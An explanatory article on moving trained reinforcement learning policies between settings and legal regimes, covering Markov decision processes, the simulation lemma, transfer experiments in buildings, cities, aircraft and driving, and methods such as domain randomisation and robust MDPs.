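# Moving reinforcement learning policies between operational settings and regulatory regimes

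## What changes when a trained policy is moved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. Engineers train policies to heat buildings, drive cars, steer ships and choose treatments. They do much of the training in simulators, because a program that needs millions of attempts cannot make them on public roads or on patients. A policy's first use is therefore often already a move away from where it was trained. It moves again when an operator takes a policy that runs well in one building, city or hospital and installs it in another. Such a move can change the operational setting, meaning the physical and organisational conditions of use (equipment, climate, staffing, workload). It can also change the regulatory regime, meaning the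 laws, codes and binding norms that apply.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the task is in some state s, and the agent (the learning program) takes an action a. The task then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number, the reward r. The probabilities T are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, defines an MDP with finitely many states by its set of states, set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

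A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

Each hour, an agent switches a heater on or off in a room that is either cold or warm. An hour that begins warm adds 1 to the reward, an hour that begins cold adds 0, and each hour of heating subtracts 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9. A light, thin-walled building warms up or cools down within the hour, while a heavy masonry building does both more slowly.

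| Room now | Heater | Chance of a warm room next hour, light building | Chance of a warm room next hour, heavy building |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | 1 | 0.5 |
| cold | off | 0 | 0 |
| warm | on | 1 | 1 |
| warm | off | 0 | 0.9 |

In the light building, the best policy is to heat all the time. From a warm start, it earns a reward of 0.6 every hour, for a return of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Heating only when the room is cold saves energy but leaves the room cold every other hour, and its return is about 3.4. The always-heat policy still returns 6 from a warm start when it is moved to the heavy building. But the heavy walls can hold warmth through most unheated hours, so heating only when the room is cold returns about 8 there. Always heating keeps the occupants of the heavy building comfortable but loses about a quarter of the attainable return.

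Real agents often observe only part of the state. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of the air but not the heat in the walls. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the policy the recent history of observations and actions so that it can estimate what the sensors miss.

### Families of tasks

The two buildings are two MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards and different dynamics. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave families of this kind a formal definition. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts C, a state space and an action space that all members share, and a function that assigns to each context c an MDP M(c) with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. The context stays fixed through an episode, which is one run of the task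 from start to finish. Their examples are the age and sex of a diabetes patient, which influence how blood sugar moves over time, and the location of an instrument that measures humidity. (They shorten the name to CMDP. The same letters also stand for the constrained MDP, a different object that keeps costs apart from the reward.)

One could instead include the context in the state and use a single large MDP. Hallak and colleagues argue against this because no action leads from a state in one context to a state in another, so the large MDP is a set of unconnected pieces, and treating them as one model makes generalising harder.

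Much depends on whether the agent observes the context, such as a building's floor area, which an installer can type in. If the context is visible and takes only a few values, one can learn a separate model for each. This becomes difficult when there are nearly as many contexts as records to learn from. If the context is hidden, the agent has to infer it from how the environment responds, and Hallak and colleagues note that it then loses some reward in every new episode until it has identified the right context.

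Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the same framework in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to define moving a policy. They divide the contexts into a training set and a test set, and score a policy by its expected return averaged over the test contexts. In transfer learning, the setting where the policy is trained is called the source, and the setting where it is used is called the target.

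### Five kinds of difference

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2020) points out that source and target can differ in any component of an MDP. In practice, five kinds of difference arise when a policy is moved, and they call for different remedies.

The heavy building is a case of changed dynamics, since the goal and the heater stay the same but the physics differs. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) provides 6,000 simulated buildings for testing heating and cooling controllers, and one of its test settings varies only the climate, the size and the envelope (insulation, windows, air leakage). Practice in the source can't prepare a controller for every change. A controller trained in a simulator without power cuts, for example, has had no practice at recovering from one. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rules out such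 cases by explicitly assuming that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source.

Observations and actions can change too. A house in the Building2Building collection gives the controller 2 quantities to set and 9 to 11 readings, while a medium-sized office gives it 36 quantities to set and 25 readings. A neural network with two outputs cannot run that office until someone builds a translation between the two sets of readings and controls. The mismatch is milder in a small office where the source policy sets only the air flow to each zone and the target also lets it set the temperature of the supplied air, which raises the number of quantities to set from 5 to 10. The contextual MDP does not quite cover such cases, because its members share one action space. Taboga and colleagues work around this by describing each building as a graph of zones and equipment. Each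 node has its own readings and controls, and fixed attributes, such as the share of a wall taken up by windows, serve as the context.

The objective can also change. The reward in the same collection penalises the squared distance between each zone's temperature and its target, and adds a penalty for energy with an adjustable weight. One owner sets the weight to zero, while another sets it to 0.5 and lets the temperature drift in empty rooms. Jeen gives a simpler example of a thermostat policy trained for 22 °C in a home where the occupants now want 18 °C. In the two-state room, raising the cost of an hour's heating from 0.4 to 0.95 makes "never heat" the best policy in the light building, even though the transition probabilities are unchanged.

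The people a policy encounters behave differently from place to place and, unlike walls, react to what it does. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) sets up a case in which a simulated pedestrian takes its policy from one kind of traffic into another, where cars are fewer and slower and drivers yield much more readily. A crossing that was reckless in the source may be ordinary in the target. Kirk and colleagues note that other people can be treated mathematically as part of the dynamics, but that the methods for handling changes in people and changes in the rest of the dynamics tend to be quite different.

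The last thing that can change is the rules, meaning what the law, a code or a licence permits. They need separate treatment because a rule can change while the rest of the task stays the same.

### Turning on red

Whether a car may turn right at a red light, after stopping and finding the crossing road empty, depends on where it is. According to *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026), a set of test questions about regional driving rules, the turn is generally allowed in China and the United States but not in Japan, the United Kingdom or Singapore. This comparison is imperfect because the last three countries drive on the left, where the equivalent manoeuvre is a left turn. New York State provides a closer comparison. Drivers in most of the state may turn right on red after stopping unless a sign forbids it, but in New York City they may do so only where a sign permits it.

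Two intersections without signs, one on each side of the city line, can have the same tyre grip, the same pedestrians and identical transition probabilities. If the reward counts travel time and collisions, it is identical too, so both intersections are the same MDP with the same best policy. That policy is illegal at one of them because the absence of a sign has opposite meanings on the two sides of the line. The camera can't distinguish the two cases, since it detects no sign in either.

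When a policy was trained on dynamics that differ from those of its new setting, its errors are usually visible. For example, a heating controller leaves the room cold, or a car runs wide on a bend. Breaking a traffic law may produce no such evidence. An illegal turn on an empty road gets the car home sooner, so unless the reward function penalizes the turn, the return won't show that it was a mistake, and further training will reinforce it.

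A learner also could not infer the American rule allowing right turns on red from the purpose of traffic lights. The rule spread in the 1970s largely as a way to save fuel, which no number of simulated intersections would reveal. Under a federal statute reproduced in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), a state's energy conservation plan must include a law permitting these turns to qualify for federal aid.

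Rules can also change while a policy stays in the same place. The D.C. Council banned drivers in Washington, D.C., from turning at a steady red signal from 1 January 2025, so the source and target settings are the same streets before and after that date. The city's transport director, Sharon Kershbaum, objected that many of the cars come from Maryland and Virginia, where the turn is legal, as the Washington Examiner reported in *DC’s right-on-red ban does not have funds to be enforced*. Human drivers, like trained policies, carry habits across legal borders. The case also shows that a rule's text and its enforcement can differ, since the department had no money to warn drivers about the ban. When Ma and colleagues select situations in which countries differ, they consider not only whether a manoeuvre is legal but also how strictly the rules are enforced, how far drivers usually comply, and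 whether there is infrastructure, such as bus lanes or box junctions, that some rules depend on.

### Three ways to move a policy

The simplest option is zero-shot transfer, which means using the policy unchanged, with no training in the target setting and no data from it. Kirk and colleagues want this to work because current methods often need too many attempts, or take too many risks, to learn after deployment, and because a policy that has to pass an expensive verification or audit would have to pass it again after every update.

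An operator can also adapt the policy using data from the target or a simulator of it. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* states the typical version of the problem: achieve a high reward in the target, given plenty of interaction with the source but only a small number of interactions with the target. A policy that learns in the target makes mistakes there, and a simulator that resembles the target takes work to build. The policy can learn the red-light ban from target data only if the data record a penalty or the conduct of people who obey the ban, and from a simulator only if its builder included the ban.

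The remaining option is to give the policy a description of the target, c, as an additional input, so that it becomes π(a | s, c). The description might be a floor area, a patient's medical history, or a page of the local traffic code in plain language. The operator then changes the input instead of the policy. This requires that the input varied during training. If a policy was trained under a single speed limit, it had no data from which to learn how its driving should change with the limit.

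The borders are not sharp. A policy with a memory can estimate the context while it runs, without being given a description of it or being retrained, and Kirk and colleagues count that as zero-shot. Ma and colleagues likewise leave the name of the country out of their test questions, so a model has to infer it from road signs and licence plates. How much a policy or model can infer depends on what it can observe. It can infer a good deal about a building's walls from a few hours of heating and cooling, but it cannot tell from a New York plate whether the car waiting in front is inside the city.

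Anyone who moves a policy has to answer three questions. The first is whether the policy still works. One common measure is the generalisation gap, which is the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts. This measure can be misleading. For example, the always-heat policy has a gap of zero in the heavy building from a warm start, because its return is 6 in both training and test, but a return of 8 was possible.

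How hard it is to remove a local rule from a policy depends on where the rule is stored. Suppose a driving policy trained for Manhattan does not turn right on red at an intersection without a sign. This may come from a penalty in the reward, from recordings of local drivers that the policy learned to copy, or from a separate filter that blocks the turn after the policy proposes it. The car's behavior on the street looks the same in all three cases. An engineer adapting the car for Albany, where the turn is legal, can remove the filter as a unit, but the penalty's effect is spread across the weights of a neural network and cannot be deleted separately.

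The turn-on-red rule fits in a sentence, but New York City's version has an exception for signs. If engineers want the next operator to be able to replace the rule, the replaceable part needs to include both the rule's text and a defined connection to the camera output.

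## How well policies work in a new setting without adaptation

Operators would like to install a policy in a new setting without adapting it. Researchers have tested this for houses, cities and aircraft. Many of the policies still did a useful job, but some failed badly in particular settings, and an average over settings can hide those failures. A result from the theory of MDPs helps explain why the same small difference between settings can be harmless in one case and ruinous in another.

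### The simulation lemma

Take one policy and run it in two MDPs that share their states and actions but differ slightly in rewards and dynamics. Let e_R be the largest difference in expected reward in any state. Let e_P be the largest difference in transition probabilities, measured as total variation, which is the share of probability one would have to shift to turn one distribution over next states into the other. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the policy's expected returns V and V′ in the two MDPs satisfy

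|V − V′| ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γ · e_P · R_max / (1 − γ)²

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound grows linearly with the horizon for reward error but quadratically for transition error, because a wrong transition puts the agent in a wrong state, which affects later steps.

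Suppose two settings have identical rewards, R_max is 1, and the transition probabilities differ by 0.01. At γ = 0.9, a policy's returns in the two settings can differ by at most 0.9, out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of 100, which excludes almost no possible difference.

Some of that growth comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds a fresh error of e_P at every step, so that after enough steps the errors add up to more than the whole probability. They track instead how much probability the two processes still share, which is at least (1 − e_P)ᵗ after t steps. With R_max = 1 this gives a smaller bound:

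|V − V′| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_P))

They also prove that no smaller bound is possible. For a transition error of 0.01 and no reward error, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Classical bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The exact figures are less alarming at γ = 0.99, but the guarantee still disappears as the horizon grows. An error that occurs once in a hundred steps hardly matters when only ten steps count, but it will almost certainly occur when a thousand do.

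How much a transition error lowers the return depends on whether the policy can recover. Suppose a heater keeps a room warm, each hour that begins warm earns 1, and γ is 0.99. In the source, the heater never fails, and the return from a warm start is 100. In the target, it fails in one hour out of a hundred. If the room is cold for an hour and the heater then works again, the return is 99. If the failure trips a breaker that nobody resets, the return is about 50, which is the worst case in the table. The transition error is 0.01 in both cases. Lobel and Parr's proof uses a two-state example with the same structure as the breaker case.

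The lemma also uses the largest error over all states, including states that the policy never reaches. Between the light and heavy buildings described earlier, the policy of always heating has a transition error of 0.5, because the probability that a heated cold room warms up within the hour differs by that amount. At γ = 0.9, the exact worst-case difference in return for an error of that size is 8.2, but the actual difference is zero from a warm start and 0.8 from a cold start. When the bound is large, the theory therefore can't guarantee that a transfer will succeed, but the transfer may still succeed.

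An operator may care more about how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the target than about how its return changes. Lobel and Parr show that if the policy is optimal in the source, this shortfall is at most twice the bound.

### Distance from the source

Theoretical guarantees are weak over long horizons, so engineers have to measure how well a policy transfers. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at some values of a context variable and ran them unchanged at others, on traffic tasks and on standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Performance fell as the target moved away from the source. They model the drop as linear in the distance between contexts, θ|x − x′|, where x and x′ are the source and target contexts and θ is the slope, though they note that the measured curves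 are not strictly linear. They use the model to choose a few source contexts to train on.

The straight line depends on the assumption that small changes in context make small changes in the task. That is reasonable for the angle of a robot arm, which is Cho and colleagues' example. It fails for some of the test environments in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), where the context is either 1 or −1 and the value −1 reverses the effect of the agent's actions. A controller that suits one value therefore pushes the wrong way under the other. The rule for turning right on red changes just as abruptly at the New York City limits.

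### One hundred houses

The Building2Building collection holds 1,000 buildings of each of six types. Taboga and colleagues use it to test four kinds of shift separately: a new reward, a new climate and construction, added or removed controls, and a different type of building, such as a warehouse instead of a shop.

Their main experiment on dynamics uses 100 test houses from a generator that reproduces the housing stock of Québec. The task is to hold a constant temperature through 90 days of winter, with a decision every five minutes and no charge for energy. They trained three kinds of policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm:

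- 100 specialists, each trained in one of the test houses and scored only there. They set the standard that a transferred policy could hope to reach.
- A general policy, which moved to a new training house after every simulated winter and never trained in the test houses.
- A policy trained in the same way as the general one but with five extra inputs describing the house, among them its floor area and year of construction.

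The specialists had the best median score by a substantial margin. The policy with the extra inputs came second and the general policy third. All three held the temperature around the target in most houses. The specialists did consistently well, but both shared policies had a long tail of poor results, which Taboga and colleagues interpret as the transfer failing in a few houses.

A tail of failures appeared even though all the houses are in one climate zone. The extra inputs raised the typical score but did not eliminate these failures. One possible reason is that the year a house was built is only a rough guide to how well it holds heat.

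Part of the specialists' lead may come from having more practice in the test house. Every policy trained for 4 million steps, or about 154 winters. A specialist spent all of them in the house where it was later scored, while a shared policy could have trained in fewer than a fifth of its roughly 900 training houses. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of serving many houses from the effect of having too little practice in each.

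A policy may also score poorly after a move for reasons unrelated to the move. Taboga and colleagues trained separate PPO policies for eight retail stores and compared them with a reactive controller, which uses conventional logic to adjust air flow and air temperature as rooms drift from their targets. Across four tasks and two seasons, the learned policies beat the reactive controller in 2 of 64 comparisons, all in the stores where they had trained. Anyone who moved one of these policies and found it worse than the existing controller at the new site would learn little about transfer.

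### Why one set of reward weights fails across buildings

The size of the energy penalty in the Building2Building reward depends on the equipment, building type and climate, so a weight that slightly discourages waste in one building could make the penalty far outweigh the comfort term in another.

Taboga and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing each term by a constant. For temperature, the constant is 1, since a degree means the same thing everywhere. For energy, it is the reactive controller's average consumption in that type of building and climate zone. With a weight of 0.5, running the equipment at its usual level then adds the same penalty as leaving the rooms about 0.7 °C off target (because 0.7² is about 0.5), whether the office is small or large.

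Policies trained with weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in a small office and a medium-sized one behaved differently at the same weight. In the medium-sized office, the typical temperature error barely changed as the weight rose, but in the small office, the policy turned the heating and cooling off at high weights.

The constants equalise a conventional controller's energy use across buildings, but buildings still differ in how much comfort they lose per unit of energy saved, which depends on how fast their temperature drifts when the equipment is off. At a weight of 5, switching everything off scores better than perfect comfort at the usual consumption as long as the rooms stay within about 2.2 °C of target. Some buildings will do that through much of a mild season. Taboga and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 for the benchmark because none of the buildings in their small test set produced a degenerate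 policy at that weight, in winter or summer. Anyone using a different building would have to repeat the check.

### Five cities

Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, trained one heating and cooling policy in each of London, New York, Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore, and ran every policy in every city. Each policy sets the ventilation rate and the indoor temperatures at which heating and air conditioning start. The reward gives comfort a weight of 0.9 and energy a weight of 0.1, and it treats 18 to 24 °C as comfortable. They trained the policies on one year of weather and tested them on another.

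The Beijing policy earned more than the simulator's default settings in all four of the other cities. It did slightly worse than the local policies in New York and London, and as well or better in Hong Kong and Singapore. The Singapore policy was the only one of the five that did not beat the defaults when moved. Yu and colleagues gave each policy one to five points in each city according to its performance. Ranked by total points, from best to worst, the policies were New York, Beijing, Hong Kong, London, and Singapore.

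They suggest that a source with more varied temperatures produces a policy that transfers better. Beijing has cold winters and hot summers, so a policy developed there is trained on both heating and cooling. Singapore is hot all year, so a policy trained there has almost no cold hours to learn from, and its behavior in a London January depends on how its neural network extrapolates. This problem is separate from the one the simulation lemma describes, since it could arise even if the walls and equipment were identical in the two cities.

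The explanation is plausible, but five cities are too few to establish it, and adding up points discards the size of the differences. The default settings are also a weak baseline. In London and Singapore, the default threshold for air conditioning is 380 kelvin, or 107 °C, so the cooling never runs. With comfort carrying nine-tenths of the weight, any policy that cools the building in Singapore has a large advantage over the default. The policy trained in Singapore was probably some way short of the best possible one, since a policy from Beijing could match or beat it on Singapore's weather.

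Yu and colleagues also kept the policies fixed and changed the weights used to score them, as would happen if a building passed to an owner who cared more about energy bills. In London and New York, the default settings scored higher than the learned policies once the weight on energy passed about 0.5. In the three other cities, the learned policies stayed ahead up to a higher weight, because they improved comfort there much more than they increased energy use.

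### One policy in five aircraft

Designers can make a policy easier to transfer by choosing what it controls. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a simulator of air combat beyond visual range, the policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and decides when to fire. A separate low-level controller, tuned for the particular aircraft, turns those commands into movements of the throttle and control surfaces. A command such as "turn 20 degrees right" then means much the same thing for every aircraft, even though aircraft respond very differently to the same control inputs.

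Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16, froze it, and ran it for 960 one-on-one engagements in each of five aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent. They did this once with each aircraft's own low-level controller and once with the F-16's controller in every aircraft. They also trained a second policy on all five aircraft.

| Aircraft | F-16 policy, aircraft's own controller | F-16 policy, F-16 controller | Policy trained on all five, aircraft's own controller |
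|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 65.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 52.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 33.5% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 47.1% |

Across the four aircraft that were new to it, the F-16 policy won 45.5% of engagements with controllers tuned to those aircraft and 13.2% without them. Training on all five aircraft did not make up for a controller tuned to the wrong one. The policy trained that way also performed far worse without matching controllers, winning fewer than 1% of its engagements in the F/A-18 and the F-22.

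Win rates are hard to compare across aircraft because some aircraft are better than others. A scripted policy also did best in the F-22, so the learned policy's 80% win rate there does not mean that it suits the F-22 more than the F-16 it trained on. Comparisons within a row are more reliable, but they still use totals from an old experiment. Sun and Tan could not recover the experiment's individual records, and they do not treat the results as a ranking of training methods.

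The policy itself was not adapted, but someone had to build and tune a lower-level controller for each aircraft. Buildings often have such a controller already. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) use a policy that adjusts the thermostat and leaves the heat pump to its existing controller. This does not remove every difference. In a zone with different physics, a policy trained on a single simulated zone still cost about twice as much as one trained by domain randomisation, that is, across many randomly varied versions of the simulator.

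### Averages and tails

Without matching controllers, the F-16 policy won an average of 13% of its engagements across the four new aircraft. It won about a quarter in two of them and almost none in the other two. The result therefore depends on which aircraft a buyer flies, and a buyer who knew only the average might expect the policy to be equally weak in all four.

Frequent failures after a transfer show up in an average, but a few failures among many successes are easier to miss. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that a driving policy moved from Boston to Singapore reached its goal in only 42% of scenarios. Following what has become standard practice, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* samples 20 contexts, runs the agent ten times in each, averages the returns over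 the contexts, and reports an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Averaging over the contexts alone would give 95% to a policy with a perfect score in 19 contexts and zero in the twentieth. Taboga and colleagues report a median over 100 houses, which does not change when the three worst houses get worse. Their results show the worst houses only because they also plot the temperature error for the whole set of test houses.

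Small tests can miss rare failures. If a policy fails in 3% of buildings, a random sample of 20 buildings has a 54% chance of containing no failures, and a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance.

A company that runs a thousand buildings and can send an engineer to the ones where the policy does badly may reasonably care most about the average, since it reflects the total. The owner of a single house cannot spread the risk across buildings. If the policy fails because of how the house is built, it will keep failing there every winter, so the risk does not even out over time either.

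The conventional reactive controller that Taboga and colleagues tuned once for each type of building and climate zone also left some buildings with large temperature errors. They attribute these errors to the shared settings. Small buildings that gain and lose heat quickly are especially sensitive to those settings, so an installer could identify risky buildings in advance. But Taboga and colleagues report no common trait among the houses where the learned policies failed, so an installer has no comparable way to screen for them.

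## Training one policy for many settings

Engineers who want a policy to work in many buildings can train it in many versions of a simulator. They can maximise its average return over the versions, give it each version's parameters as inputs, give it a memory so it can infer those parameters, or maximise its return in the worst version. Even with two settings, these choices produce different policies.

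The heating agent described earlier receives a reward of 1 for each hour that begins warm and loses 0.4 for each hour of heating. In this example, one in four training simulators models the light building, the rest model the heavy one, and every run starts warm.

| Policy | Return, light building | Return, heavy building | Average over training | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
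| Heat only when the room is cold | 3.4 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Know the building and use its best policy | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Leave the heater off for an hour, then decide | 5.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

A policy that receives only the room's current temperature must behave the same way in both buildings. Among such policies, heating only when cold has the best average, and always heating has the best worst case, because no policy can earn more than 6 in the light building. A policy that also receives the type of building can match the best policy for each building.

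The policy in the last row needs a memory. After an unheated hour, the light building is always cold, while the heavy one is still warm nine times out of ten. If the room goes cold, the policy treats the building as light unless an hour of heating fails to warm the room. The test lowers the score by half a point in the light building.

The average also depends on the mix of simulators. If more than about 44% of them were light buildings, always heating would have the better average too.

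### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, an engineer decides which simulator parameters are uncertain and sets a range for each. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a value from each range. The policy runs the episode without receiving those values, and the learning algorithm updates it. The objective is the average return over the distribution p of simulated settings c:

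maximise over π: E_{c∼p} [ G(π, c) ]

The method became popular in robotics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an object detector from 2017 that trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Researchers then randomised physical quantities such as mass and friction in the same way.

A policy trained like this is often a compromise. *Phys2Real* (2025) describes the result as averaged behaviour that gives up performance for robustness. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured the lost performance on a simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length. The engineer's first guess was 1 for both, and the true values were 2 and 1.5. Returns are negative, and higher is better. A policy trained at the first guess scored −771 on the hidden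 pendulum. Training across values from 0.3 to 3 gave −749, which is no significant improvement. Estimating the mass and length from ten trial runs and training at the estimate raised the score to −344.

Once Rizvi and Tomar had any measurements, randomising around the estimate made the policy worse. But the experiment favoured measurement, because only two quantities were unknown and the simulator's equations were exactly right. They expect randomisation to be more useful on a real machine, which may have friction, slack or delays that the simulator leaves out. They also note that the policies trained with the widest randomisation ranges may have needed longer training.

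### How wide the range should be

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO learns from its most recent attempts, soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the task and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and with four ranges of randomisation, from narrow to extensive. Body mass varied by up to 15% either way in the narrow range, and from half to 1.8 times its normal value in the extensive range.

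The policies were tested in 15 near-normal versions of each task and in 15 shifted versions, in which masses, for example, differed from normal by 15 to 30%. The shifted versions lay outside the narrow range but inside the two widest.

None of the three algorithms was consistently more robust than the others. All three could benefit from randomisation, but the effect varied by task, and several combinations of algorithm and task did worse with broader ranges. Even in the shifted tests, the two widest ranges did not reliably beat the narrower ones. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well even though every shifted version of the task lay outside the training range. Hamed and colleagues point out that a wider range makes the task harder to learn and gives the policy less practice in each part of that range.

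The algorithms differed more clearly in the simulated steps and time they needed for training. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps, but PPO often reached a high return in less time because it ran 2,048 simulators in parallel, while the other two each ran one. The training times therefore compare the usual set-ups rather than the algorithms. For the transfer tests, Hamed and colleagues used only the best training run, so the results do not show how often training across a wide range fails.

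Instead of fixing the range, engineers can let it change as the policy learns. OpenAI widened the ranges as its policy improved when it trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Boitel and Zhang use a related method for heating. Their simulator has 25 parameters, covering the building's envelope, its internal mass, the heat pump and the existing low-level controller. A neural network represents the distribution over all 25 together, so it can learn, for instance, that two parameters tend to rise together. Training alternates between two stages:

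1. The policy trains in zones drawn from the current distribution. It never receives the 25 values, but it has a memory.
2. The program samples candidate zones and scores them. A zone scores higher if the policy does well in it, if its physics is plausible, and if the current distribution rarely produces it. The distribution then shifts towards the high-scoring zones.

The plausibility score also penalises zones that a fixed-setpoint controller cannot keep comfortable. This keeps training stable but could exclude some difficult real buildings.

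Boitel and Zhang compared the policy with a conventional controller at a constant temperature setting, with a PPO policy trained in one fixed zone, and with model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead using an explicit model of the building. The cost measure combines energy, comfort and strain on the equipment.

| Test | Against constant setting | Against PPO without randomisation | Against MPC |
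|---|---|---|---|
| Zone where PPO trained | 70.4% cheaper | 8.7% dearer | not reported |
| Zone with different physics | 60.1% cheaper | 51.4% cheaper | 46.6% dearer |
| Building with three connected zones | 67.9% cheaper | not reported | 14.5% dearer |

The policy's 8.7% loss in the familiar zone was the tradeoff for much better performance in the unfamiliar one. In the single-zone test, MPC had an exact model of the zone, which an installer would rarely have. The gap to MPC was smaller in the three-zone building, but MPC may have been a weaker standard there because it planned for each zone separately even though heat flows between them. These results are simulated, come from a short preliminary training run, and include only one zone with different physics.

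### Giving the policy the setting's parameters

Context conditioning also optimizes average performance across settings, but it trains the kind of policy described earlier, π(a | s, c), which receives the setting's parameters as inputs. During training, the simulator draws a setting and passes its parameters to the policy with each observation. At installation, someone measures the parameters or looks them up. In principle, the best policy with these inputs performs at least as well on average as the best one without them, because its actions need not depend on them.

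One network may fail to learn many tasks at once. Cho and colleagues trained policies to control traffic signals on roads with 50 different speed limits. Separate policies for each limit scored 0.886 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single policy that received the limit as an input scored 0.608. Training in one setting can undo what the network learned in another, which is called negative transfer. In the Building2Building experiment, the policy received five inputs describing each house but still failed in some houses.

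Engineers usually feed the parameters to the network by appending them to the observations. Biedenkapp (2026) reports in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that this suits some algorithms better than others and can require very different training settings. One alternative is a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the parameters as input and produces some or all of the policy's weights.

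Often nobody knows the parameters. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained a robot arm to push a box whose physical properties it could not observe directly. They added an estimator, a small network that takes a set of recent transitions (state, action, next state) and outputs an estimate of the context. They trained the estimator in three ways:

- to reproduce the true parameters, which the simulator knows;
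- to produce whatever summary best helps a second network predict the next state;
- to produce whatever summary most improves the policy's own return.

Policies with an estimator beat plain domain randomisation both in simulation and on the real arm. The best way to train the estimator depended on the task. One argument for the third way is that a full list of physical parameters can include details that don't affect the right action, but this way was not always the best.

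### Inferring the setting from experience

A policy with a memory can do the estimating itself. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy over a family of tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. In the memory-based version, the program draws a task and keeps it fixed while the policy acts, often for several episodes. The policy's inputs include its past actions, observations and rewards, and it is trained to maximize the total return over the whole period. It can therefore gain from an action that brings little immediate reward but reveals which task it is in, like the unheated hour in the table.

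RL² is the earliest and simplest such method, according to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It uses a recurrent network, whose memory is a set of numbers carried from one step to the next. At deployment, the network's weights stay fixed and only this memory changes. The survey notes that recurrent networks tend to store information specific to their training tasks, so these policies have trouble with other tasks.

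Newer methods have reduced this problem. *METTA* (2026) uses a more expressive memory that continues to adapt during use. On a robot manipulation benchmark, it outperformed the comparison methods by up to about 40% in success rate on kinds of task not included in training. This result is encouraging for moves between settings, but adaptation still requires experience in the target setting. Trial and error is acceptable when a robot can retry a failed grasp, but not when a mistake could run a ship aground. If exploration must stay within safety limits, training has to include those limits.

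### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every set of probabilities considered plausible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who has only a limited record of past transitions and includes everything consistent with it. The objective is the highest guaranteed return:

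maximise over π: min_{P∈𝒫} G(π, P)

This is hard to solve for an arbitrary set. Researchers therefore commonly assume that the worst case can be chosen independently for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it to keep the problem tractable. The best robust value of a state then depends only on the values of the states that can follow it:

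V(s) = max_a min_{P∈𝒫(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

An algorithm starts with a guess for V and applies this equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

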